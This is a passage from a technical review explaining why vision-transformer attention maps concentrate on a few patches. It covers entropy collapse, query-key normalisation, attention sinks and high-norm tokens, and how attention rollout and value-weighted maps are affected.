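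Queries and keys can also make each other grow. The derivative of a score with respect to the query is proportional to the key, and its derivative with respect to the key is proportional to the query. If attention to a token reduces the loss, training lengthens both its key and the queries that match it, and as each gets longer, the updates to the other get larger. Govindarajan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which half of the examples contained an easy but unreliable clue. In many of the runs where the model failed to learn the rule that worked for all examples, the keys of tokens with this clue kept getting longer.

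The same growth appears in the matrices that produce queries and keys. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Veličković and colleagues prove that the range of the unscaled scores, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, is at most

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y \rVert \max_i \lVert x_i \rVert$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, $y$ is the token that asks and $x_i$ are the tokens it can attend to. Layer normalisation limits the lengths of the token vectors, so a model that needs sharper attention has to enlarge the matrices. The condition is easy to meet, though. If normalised tokens in ViT-B/16 have a length of about 28, singular values of 0.2 already allow a range of 7.5.

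Common optimisers promote this growth. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues show in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) that the largest singular value of an idealised update by Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, can grow with the square root of the matrix's width. Wide layers may therefore develop large scores quickly unless the learning rate is low.

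Yoshihara compared fixing all singular values of the attention matrices in a small GPT-2 language model with letting them grow. Training became unstable in both configurations where the values in the attention layers could grow, but was normal where they were fixed. Letting the values grow in the MLP layers did not cause instability. This is consistent with larger singular values producing larger scores, which then saturate the softmax, but Yoshihara used few runs and did not measure scores, entropy or gradients during training.

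### Entropy collapse

Zhai and colleagues use the term "entropy collapse" for attention entropy that falls abnormally low during training. They averaged the entropy over queries, heads and images and tracked it in several kinds of transformer. In a vision transformer trained with a carefully tuned recipe, sharp drops in entropy coincided with swings in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell almost to zero in all layers and training diverged.

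They also prove a lower bound on the entropy $H$ of a row with $T$ tokens:

$$H \ge \ln\bigl(1+(T-1)\beta\bigr) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $W_K W_Q^T$ times that of $XX^T$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $X$ holds the token vectors. With 196 tokens, the guaranteed minimum entropy is 5.28 nats at $\sigma = 0$, 3.66 at $\sigma = 5$ and only 0.09 at $\sigma = 10$. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\sigma$ grows, but a low minimum does not mean that attention will collapse, because the actual entropy can be far above it. In a real model $\sigma$ can easily be much larger than 10, since it includes the combined size of all token vectors.

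Zhai and colleagues tested the link more directly by training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k and suddenly lowering the temperature to a tenth of its value, which multiplied all scores by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, the entropy in the first layer dropped almost to zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the drop was smaller and the model recovered, but it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed one.

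This makes a causal link plausible, but such a large intervention also gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Zhai and colleagues leave open whether collapse causes instability. They also report that collapse tended to come with large gradients, which seems at odds with a vanishing Jacobian. This may be partly because the Jacobian covers only one step of the calculation. Gradients still flow through the value vectors, and the large matrices and long vectors behind a collapse can amplify any gradients that pass through them.

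Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is its largest singular value and $\gamma$ is a learned number. The model can still learn large singular values, but it has to do so through $\gamma$, which changes more slowly. In a test of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start), seven of the ordinary ViT-B models diverged. With σReparam and without the usual normalisation layers, all eight trained successfully and reached 81.4% accuracy on average.

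Fixing the singular values without the learned factor gave stable training but only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the best σReparam model of the same size. Successful models apparently need some freedom to make attention sharp. Entropy fell steadily during successful training with σReparam, so a decline in entropy alone does not indicate failure.

### Normalised queries and keys

A more direct remedy limits the lengths of the queries and keys. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues adopted it for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Models with about 8 billion parameters had diverged after a few thousand training steps because extremely large scores made their attention almost one-hot. Normalising each query and key before the dot product prevented this:

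$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\text{LN}(XW^Q)\,\text{LN}(XW^K)^T\right)$$

Before any learned scaling, LN gives each query and key vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$. A score then lies between $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$, or between −8 and 8 for a head of the size used in ViT-B/16. Two scores can therefore differ by up to 16, more than twice the gap that gives one patch 90% of the weight. Query-key normalisation stops scores from growing without limit, but it does not guarantee a map with visible detail.

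Govindarajan and colleagues object that this method gives all tokens in a layer the same scaling, so they cannot differ freely in how sharply they attend. Their alternative, QUEST, normalises only the keys:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(Q\bar{K}^T\right)$$

The bar means that every key has length 1, and QUEST does not divide by $\sqrt{d}$. A key's direction determines its rank among the other keys, and the query's length determines how sharp the row is. A query needs a length of at least about 3.7 to put 90% of its weight on one of 196 patches. A row can still be highly concentrated, but a token can no longer gain extra weight by having a long key.

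ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, averaged 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet over three runs with QUEST, 72.6% with standard attention and 71.6% with query-key normalisation as in ViT-22B. These results support QUEST for small models but cannot show whether it would replace query-key normalisation at 22 billion parameters, where stability was the main problem.

Govindarajan and colleagues also show a photograph of several macaws. The standard model's heat maps concentrated on a few of the birds, and when noise covered that part of the image, the model predicted a spoonbill. The QUEST model's map covered the birds more evenly, and the model still recognised macaws when noise hid some of them. In this case the concentration was real and mattered for the prediction. However, this is only one photograph, and the maps are class-specific heat maps made with AG-CAM, not plain attention weights.

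### More patches spread attention out

The number of patches has the opposite effect to growing scores. If the scores in a row span a range of at most $\delta$, Veličković and colleagues show that every weight among $n$ tokens satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le a_j \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The largest possible numerator is $e^{s_{\max}/\theta}$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{s_{\min}/\theta}$, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit follows in the same way. As $n$ grows with $\delta$ and $\theta$ fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. A single attention head trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 showed this effect, as its attention gradually approached an even spread in larger sets.

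The result extends to whole transformers whose inputs come from a finite set. Pixel values have limits too, so the same reasoning applies to images. But the proof only shows that attention must spread out once there are enough patches, and that number may be far larger than any practical image has.

An image of 896 by 896 pixels has 3136 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 16 times as many as an image of 224 by 224. In the worked example, suppose each old patch splits into several smaller ones with the same score. The exception is the outlier, which remains a single small patch, while the rest of its old square becomes ordinary background.

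| Image side in pixels | Patches | Range needed for 90% on one patch | Outlier's weight | Weight of the whole object | Object patch on the colour range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 196 | 7.5 | 0.655 | 0.240 | 0.017 |
| 448 | 784 | 8.9 | 0.322 | 0.472 | 0.017 |
| 896 | 3136 | 10.2 | 0.106 | 0.622 | 0.017 |

At 896 pixels, the object receives most of the attention weight, but its patches are as dark as before because their brightness after min-max scaling depends only on the scores. Higher resolution can therefore make attention less concentrated and still leave the map almost black. If the outlier instead became 16 patches with the same high score, each region would keep its share of the weight and the map would look the same as it did at 224 pixels.

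Bruce measured this spread in the same six classifiers, trained at 224 pixels, by running them at up to 896 pixels. The highest patch score in the class token's row hardly changed, while the entropy rose by 0.98 to 1.00 nats for each unit of $\ln n$. At that rate, the effective number of patches grows almost in proportion to the total number, so attention still covers roughly the same effective share of the image. Higher entropy at higher resolution therefore doesn't show that a model attends to more of the scene.

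DeiT-S's accuracy, however, fell from 79.9% at 224 pixels to 31.3% on crops enlarged to 896 pixels. Bruce then multiplied all attention scores by the logarithm of the new token count divided by the logarithm of the old one, which is 1.52 at this size, and accuracy rose to 53.2%. This change improved accuracy on enlarged crops for ten of eleven public classifiers, but none regained its original accuracy at 896 pixels or above.

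The spread of attention explains only part of the loss. When Bruce copied every patch token inside seven of the public models instead of enlarging the image, accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 6.1 points. Enlarging an image multiplies the patches but not the class token, so the class token loses part of its share of attention. Raising only the class token's score improved accuracy on enlarged crops by 19.6 points in AugReg2 ViT-B, a model that had gained nothing from larger scores.

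Multiplying the scores can improve the predictions but also make the map emptier. In the worked example at 896 pixels, it would raise the outlier's weight from 11% to 56% and reduce the object's from 62% to 40%. The object patches would drop from 1.7% to 0.2% of the colour range, so on a scale of 256 shades they would be the same colour as the background.

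## Finding out why attention falls on a few patches

A bright patch in an attention map can have three causes. The patch may show something that matters for the predicted class. The head may attend to a fixed position in the grid, whatever the image shows there. Or the patch may be an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention from most queries regardless of its content. Su and colleagues call a token a sink only if it also carries little information about the task.

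All three causes can produce the same row of weights, so entropy and the largest weight cannot tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires looking at other images, other queries and the token vectors.

### Signs of each cause

| Check | The patch matters for the class | The head attends to a fixed position | The patch is a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same head, other images | The bright patch moves with the object | It stays in the same square | It moves, usually to plain background |
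| Same image, other queries | It is bright for some queries or for all | It is in the same square for all queries, or at the same offset from each | It is bright for nearly all queries |
| Length of the token's vector | Ordinary | Ordinary | Often far greater than for other patches |
| Content of the patch | The object or its typical surroundings | Anything | Little detail, much like the neighbouring patches |

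No single check is enough. Position, for example, can mislead because sinks also favour certain places. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that some grid positions in DINOv2 held an abnormally long token vector in more than 20% of images. These positions formed vertical stripes because a step in training shrank the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid without smoothing. Smoothing removed the stripes, but the long vectors were still more common near the borders, where photographs tend to show background. A patch that is bright in the same place on the attention maps of a fifth of all images may therefore still be a sink. A head that attends to a fixed position should pick it in nearly every image.

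Checking other queries means looking at a column of the attention matrix instead of a row. A sink appears there as a bright vertical stripe. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, measure its strength as the average weight that token $j$ receives from $n$ queries:

$$\text{sink}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a_{ij}$$

The worked example specifies only the class token's row, in which the outlier has a weight of 0.655. The outlier's sink strength would be 0.655 if all 196 patches gave it the same weight, and about 0.008 if they spread their attention evenly. The class token's map would be identical in both cases.

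Su and colleagues describe a rule that counts a token as a sink if its column sum exceeds the average column sum by a large factor, such as 1000. A factor of 1000 cannot work for ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, which has 197 tokens. Each row sums to 1, so the average column sum is also 1, and no column can sum to more than 197.

A stripe can also come from an object, since some deep heads in DeiT-Base attend to the most prominent object from every query. Telling such an object from a sink then requires checking the patch's content and its vector. The sparse repeating patterns in supervised ViT-B/16 and CLIP look more like sinks, because they recur across queries but move from image to image.

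If a patch shows no sign of being a sink or a fixed position, it may well matter for the class. This cannot be proved from attention weights; it requires changing the patch and observing the prediction.

### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues noticed the problem because DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels and had worked well with DINO. The class token's attention maps in DINOv2 had bright spots in the background. The maps of DeiT-III, which was trained with labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained with captions, had them too, but DINO's did not.

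They then measured the norm, or length, of every patch token's output vector in DINOv2's largest model, ViT-g. Most norms lay between 0 and 100, but a small separate group was much higher. They set a cutoff of 150 by hand to separate the two groups, and 2.37% of the tokens exceeded it. On a 16 by 16 grid, that is about six patches per image.

These high-norm tokens separated from the others around layer 15 of the model's 40. They appeared only after about a third of training. Of six model sizes, from Tiny to giant, only the three largest had them.

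Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before any attention step. They found that high-norm tokens mostly came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A model can discard the content of such a patch and lose little information, because the neighbours contain nearly the same content.

Linear probes then tested what information the final token vectors contained. A linear probe is a simple model trained on these vectors without changing the vision transformer. If it predicts something accurately, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form. For the classification probes, a single randomly chosen token represented the whole image.

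| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid, % correct | 41.7 | 22.8 | |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| Type of aircraft, % correct | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car, % correct | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class, % correct | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

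High-norm tokens usually come from plain background, such as sky, yet a classifier identified the aircraft in an image far better from one of these tokens than from an ordinary one. The information about the aircraft must have reached the token through attention. The token had also lost much of the information about its own pixels and position. A bright square at such a token is therefore very weak evidence about the part of the image underneath it.

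From these results, Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models recognise redundant tokens and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim about storage, but they do not show that later layers retrieve the information, because a probe can read things that the model never uses. Better evidence comes from adding register tokens, after which the high-norm tokens appeared among the registers instead of the patches. However, they could not determine which parts of training cause high-norm tokens, and DeiT-III and OpenCLIP already had them at Base size.

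### Which models have high-norm tokens

Most of this analysis used one very large model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats it on public versions of DINO, DINOv2, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. It also includes Swin and PVT, two hierarchical designs that shrink the grid of patches in stages and have no class token.

The cutoff of 150 does not carry over to other models. In DeiT3-S, most token norms lie between 200 and 900. Baxevanakis and colleagues therefore counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. This rule finds outliers even in a model with no separate group of high-norm tokens, so it helps to plot the distribution of norms as well. OpenCLIP-B had two distinct peaks and clear artefacts. DeiT3-S had one peak with a long tail, and its maps of token norms looked noisy, without a few clear spots.

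They confirmed that large models have high-norm tokens, but also found them in small ones. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, while DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had none. Model size alone therefore does not determine whether these tokens appear.

The probes gave mixed results. In the next table, "longest" means the longest 2% of tokens.

| Model | Position, % correct: ordinary / longest | ImageNet class, % correct: ordinary / longest |
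|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5 / 7.6 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

The claim about global information had the strongest support. In DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, image classification was 10 to 18 points more accurate using the highest-norm tokens than using ordinary ones. The difference was only 1.4 points in DINOv2-S, which has no real high-norm tokens and served as a comparison.

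The claim about local information is less well supported. The longest tokens were worse at reconstructing pixels in all four of the plain vision transformers. But Baxevanakis and colleagues overstate the result for position when they write that the pattern persists in smaller models. There was almost no difference in DeiT3-M, and in OpenCLIP-B the longest tokens were right slightly more often, although their average error was larger. Ordinary tokens in these two models hold little position information, so the longest tokens could not hold much less.

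High-norm tokens came from redundant patches in DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. This tendency was weak in Swin-S and absent in PVT-b2. The positions of PVT-b2's highest-norm tokens could be predicted perfectly from the tokens themselves, and these tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classification. The perfect score might only mean that they occupy very few positions. Either way, the storage explanation does not fit this model.

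In DINOv2-L, some of the brightest patches in the attention map had ordinary norms at the output. Darcet and colleagues had treated bright spots and high-norm tokens as the same thing, which was reasonable for DINOv2-G, where the attention and norm maps look nearly identical. In other models, a patch with an ordinary norm may still be a sink.

Examining the vectors inside the attention step can reveal more than examining the output. In the last layer of DINOv2-S and DINOv2-L, certain tokens had long keys, which can attract attention from many queries, but short values, which limit the effect of that attention. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, the unusual tokens had short keys and short values. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across the four models, but the unusual tokens had short values in all of them. This observation rests on visualizations of five images, so it needs a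 larger test.

### Heads with nothing to add

Short values are what one would expect if sinks allow heads to do nothing. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, proposed this explanation while looking for the source of extreme activations, which make it hard to store a model's numbers with only 8 bits. Their argument has four steps:

1. For some tokens, a head has nothing useful to add. Its weights must still sum to 1, so it cannot simply ignore every token. It can keep its output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on tokens with very short values. Background patches suit this role because they hold little information that other tokens need.
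2. To put nearly all the weight on these tokens, the head needs a large gap between their scores and all others.
3. Layer normalisation rescales the token vectors before the attention step. The previous layer must therefore produce extreme numbers in some dimensions for a large enough gap to remain.
4. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so there is always some gradient that widens the gap further. The extreme numbers grow as training continues.

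Because of the residual connection, a head with zero output leaves the token as it was.

The idea came from BERT, a language model in which some heads put almost all their weight on separator tokens and punctuation whose values are very small. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko and colleagues then examined ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Its extreme activations occurred mostly in uninformative patches, and a head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. These patches had clearly smaller values than the others, but not as close to zero as in BERT. According to the paper's supplement, over 99% of the extreme activations fell in ten dimensions, and they clustered at the borders of the image.

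A patch with a high attention weight can contribute little to the head's output if its value vector is short. In the worked example, suppose the outlier's value vector has a length of 0.1 and all others have a length of 1. The outlier then contributes 0.655 × 0.1, or about 0.07, while the object's patches together contribute up to 0.24 if their value vectors point in the same direction. The object would then have more than three times the outlier's effect, although the map shows only the outlier. To check for this, one can multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector.

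Bondarenko and colleagues also tested their explanation by giving heads other ways to do nothing. One is a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and then cuts them off at zero. With the stretch limited to the lower end, it is

$$a'_{ij} = \text{clip}\bigl((1-\gamma)\,a_{ij} + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\bigr), \qquad \gamma < 0$$

At $\gamma = -0.003$, every weight below about 0.003 becomes exactly zero. In the worked example, this would remove the ordinary background patches but keep the object. The other method, gating, multiplies the head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1.

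At first, both methods worked as predicted. According to the supplement, the largest activation in ViT-S/16 averaged 358 with ordinary attention, 69 with the clipped softmax and 86 with one form of gating. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 80.75%.

Another result in the same supplement weakens the explanation. Some extreme activations appeared right after the patch embedding, before any attention. Adding a normalisation step there reduced the largest activation to 81 with ordinary softmax, and gating then lowered it only to 80. Most of the excess in this model therefore did not depend on whether heads had a direct way to do nothing. However, these figures cover only activations, and sinks could remain in the attention weights after the activations shrink.

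Some further support comes from OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues noticed that high-norm patches stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values. This suggests that the value matrix filters out whatever makes these patches unusual.

### Null sinks and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues tested several pretrained vision transformers and found that only some sinks let heads do nothing. These null sinks have values close to zero, as Bondarenko and colleagues proposed. The others, called broadcast sinks, have values of ordinary length, so every patch that attends to one receives a substantial contribution in the same direction.

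A short proof shows when a head that does nothing needs a null sink. Suppose the sink holds a share of at least $1-\epsilon$ of a query's weight, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V_{\max}$. The length of the sink's value $v_s$ then satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the output is exactly zero and the sink has 99% of the weight, the sink's value can be at most about 1% as long as the longest value. If the sink has 65.5% of the weight, as in the worked example, the limit is 53%, because the other patches have enough weight to cancel out a longer value. The length of the value is therefore a reliable sign only for very strong sinks.

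In DINOv2-G, null sinks occurred mainly in early and middle layers, and their value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks occurred mainly in deeper layers. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-G and OpenCLIP-L, the main sink was the class token in early layers and patches in later ones. This may be one reason why bright background patches appear in maps from late layers but not in earlier ones. Some heads of DINOv2-L had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while others in the same layer never had one, so an average over heads can misrepresent both.

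Fesser and colleagues then intervened in the models and measured how much the final patch tokens changed. For null sinks, setting the sink's value to zero made little difference. Replacing it with an ordinary patch's value changed the tokens much more, and so did removing the sink and distributing its attention weight over the other tokens. This is strong evidence for the explanation by Bondarenko and colleagues, because it shows that attention to a null sink is harmless only while the sink's value is small.

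Setting the value of a broadcast sink to zero changed the patches a great deal, while replacing it with the value of a sink from another image changed them much less. The contribution of these sinks therefore matters, but it is largely the same for every image.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that patches retrieve a summary of the current image from a sink. It is consistent with the probing results of Darcet and colleagues, since a token can contain information about the image that its value vector does not pass on. The class token might also receive information that the patches do not, which the interventions would have missed because they measured only changes in the patches. For now, there is good evidence that high-norm tokens store global information, but not that the model relies on them to distribute it.

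A further experiment suggests that the two kinds of sink serve different functions. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. Adding gating reduced null sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, as expected if heads used them to do nothing, but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A model in which every head can switch itself off may therefore still produce attention maps with bright background patches.

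### Other explanations, mostly from language models

The constant contribution of broadcast sinks fits a different idea, which Su and colleagues call implicit attention bias. A bias is a fixed amount that a layer adds regardless of its input. In vision transformers, the extreme activations of sink patches stay fairly stable from image to image, and on this view the model depends on them to act as a bias. The interventions by Fesser and colleagues give this idea its most direct support in vision models.

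Some types of model seem to depend on their sinks more than others. Su and colleagues report that removing sinks severely harms vision transformers but makes little difference in some diffusion transformers, which generate images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when a visual sink was removed from vision-language models, which answer questions about images, its attention moved to a sink among the text tokens. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. A large change in the map of such a model therefore does not necessarily mean that the answer depends on something different.

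Another explanation is that sinks keep tokens from becoming too similar. Attention mixes the tokens' values in every layer, which could eventually make all tokens nearly alike. A head that puts its weight on a null sink skips this mixing. *BOS Summary* (2026) mentions this view in its overview of sink research, alongside the view that sinks carry global information.

The evidence for this explanation comes from language models. Removing null sinks damages vision transformers, as the explanation predicts, but Fesser and colleagues did not report whether the patches became more alike. They do point out that adding exactly the same contribution to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a broadcast sink could also limit mixing, even though its value is not small.

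Some explanations for attention sinks in language models cannot apply to vision transformers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces sinks at the first token to causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token's vector is not averaged with any others, so it keeps a higher variance than the rest. Vision transformers have no causal masking, so every patch can attend to every other.

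*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a mechanism that does not obviously depend on masking and helps explain why a long vector would attract attention even though layer normalisation removes differences in length. If a few dimensions are extremely large, normalisation shrinks all the others to almost nothing. Different tokens with the same large dimensions then become nearly identical inputs to the attention step, and the model can learn one key that suits them all. The measurements come from Llama 2 7B, a language model. In ViT-S/16, over 99% of the extreme activations fell in ten dimensions, which is consistent with the same process but is evidence for only one part of it.

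Sinks might also form without serving any purpose. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified attention head that learns its scores and values together. Let $p_j$ be the weight of token $j$, $s_j$ its score, and $g_j$ the extent to which its value points in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, these change at the rates

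$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = \gamma\,p_j\Bigl(g_j - \sum_k p_k g_k\Bigr), \qquad \frac{dg_j}{dt} = \gamma\,c\,p_j$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\gamma$ is a positive factor that shrinks as the loss falls. A token with an above-average value gains score and therefore weight. Its larger weight then makes its value improve faster than the others', which raises its score again. With a loss typical of classification, one token ends up with all the weight, even though an even spread could solve the task equally well. With a squared-error loss, training finishes sooner and the concentration stays partial.

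In language models of 7 billion parameters, Varre and colleagues found that attention was more concentrated with softmax than with a sigmoid, which does not make tokens compete for weight. They did not test vision transformers. Their simplified head also gives each token its own freely adjustable value, whereas a vision transformer computes the values of all patches with one shared matrix. The token that attention concentrates on grows in value during training, so the mechanism might produce a broadcast sink, but it does not explain why null sinks have values close to zero.

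## Combining heads and layers into one map

One head in a layer can concentrate its attention on a sink while another attends to the object, so many published maps combine several heads and layers. Researchers must decide whether to use one layer or all of them, how to merge the heads, whether to multiply or add the layers, and whether to weight attention by its effect on a class. Each decision changes how much of the combined map a sink takes up.

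Using only the last layer is simplest, but its tokens already mix information from many patches. Combining all layers is an attempt to trace the class token's attention back to the input patches, and it requires assumptions about how information changes as it passes through the model.

### Mean, maximum or minimum over heads

Suppose a neighbouring head has the same scores as the head in the worked example, except that the outlier scores 0, like any other background patch. In this second head, the object receives 70% of the weight. The combined map depends on how the two heads are merged.

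| Merged by | Object patch on the colour range | Outlier on the colour range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.068 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.051 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.10 |

The maximum keeps every patch that at least one head attends to strongly, so a single head with a sink is enough to darken the rest of the map. The minimum keeps only patches that all heads attend to strongly. It works well here, but it would erase an object that only one of 12 heads attends to. If the second head attended evenly to all patches, the outlier and the object would look equally bright in the minimum.

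Rows merged by maximum or minimum no longer sum to 1. Multiplying 12 layers would make their values grow with the maximum or shrink towards zero with the minimum, so the rows need rescaling first. Rows merged by the mean still sum to 1, which is one reason to prefer it when multiplying layers.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout for text models. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix $A_\ell$, mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and multiply the results:

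$$\tilde{A}_\ell = 0.5\,A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection. Each entry of $R$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from one token at the output to one token at the input, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. The rows of $R$ still sum to 1. The map is the class token's row of $R$ without its first entry.

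Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation with this change was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so rollout was hardly better than the best single layer. For a DistilBERT model that classified sentence sentiment, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

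They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout in the word-replacement test, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf left it out of their experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) because it was too slow.

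Rollout needs attention matrices that cover the whole image, so *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) leaves out Swin, which restricts attention to windows.

### A sink over twelve layers

Suppose that in each of 12 layers, a sink token attends only to itself and every other token gives it half of its attention. Mixing with the identity reduces that half to a quarter, so each layer moves a quarter of the share that is still elsewhere to the sink, and none of it leaves. After 12 layers, the share elsewhere is $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$, and the sink has about 97% of the class token's rollout.

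If the sink attends as the other tokens do, it gives half of its attention to itself and half to the rest. A quarter of its share then leaves in each layer, and the share $s$ changes as

$$s_{t+1} = 0.25\,(1-s_t) + 0.75\,s_t = 0.25 + 0.5\,s_t$$

This settles at one half, so the sink ends with about 50%. More generally, let the other tokens give the sink a fraction $p$ of their attention and let the sink give itself a fraction $r$. After $L$ layers its share is

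$$s_L = \frac{p}{p+1-r}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{p+1-r}{2}\right)^{L}\right]$$

| Sink's attention to itself | After 1 layer | After 6 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 82% | 97% |
| 90% | 25% | 74% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 49% | 50% |

Even if the sink receives 50% of the attention, the other tokens share the remaining half, so after min-max scaling the sink would be the only visible patch unless the remaining attention was also concentrated on a few patches.

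Measurements on CLIP's ViT-L/14 suggest that the sink's own attention can be closer to the first case. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) averaged attention matrices over heads for one image. In layers 9 and 10, the tokens that later became sinks attended strongly to themselves and the class token. In layers 11 to 13, they drew a large share of attention from all tokens.

Real sinks are not active in every layer, and a sink's final share depends on which layers it is active in, because rollout traces attention from the class token in the last layer back to the first. If the sink absorbs attention only in layers 7 to 12 and attends only to itself there, it holds 82% by the time the path reaches layer 6. If all tokens then attend evenly in the first six layers, most of that share spreads to other tokens, and the sink ends with 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for an ordinary patch. It would still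 be the only bright square after min-max scaling, although other tokens hold 98% of the rollout.

The order of multiplication therefore needs checking in any code. With the first layer on the left instead of the last, the same matrices would give the sink 82%. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this reversed order to remove redundant patches from vision transformers. It treats the product as a random walk in which the sink accumulates probability, and compares each token's whole row with the sink's row. Rows close to the sink's indicate background. DeiT-Base had an accuracy of 81.68% with this method, compared with 81.80% for the full model and 79.43% when the method used a single layer's matrix. A product of layers can thus separate objects from background even when a map of one of its rows would show little except the sink.

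### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only attention weights and the identity matrix. It ignores the value vectors, so a null sink, whose value vector is close to zero, counts as a major source of information. Attention to such a sink leaves the token nearly unchanged, so its weight should be counted with the identity part instead.

The fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is also a guess. It would be right if the attention step always added a vector as important as the existing one, but the proportion varies between tokens and layers.

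Rollout also leaves out the MLP blocks, which can amplify or suppress what a token already contains. It does not use the classifier, so it gives the same map for both classes when an image contains a zebra and an elephant. It cannot distinguish a patch that supports a class from one that counts against it, because attention weights are never negative.

### Weighting by the length of the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed a correction for the missing values in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of language models. They replace each attention weight by the length of the vector that the token actually contributes:

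$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\,v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$$

Here $v_j$ is the token's value vector and $W_O$ is the head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs. In the worked example, if the outlier's vector $v_j W_O$ is a tenth as long as the others, its share of the total falls from 66% to 16%, and the object's rises from 24% to 59%. The object patches move from 0.017 to 0.18 on the colour range, which makes the object visible, although the outlier is still the brightest patch.

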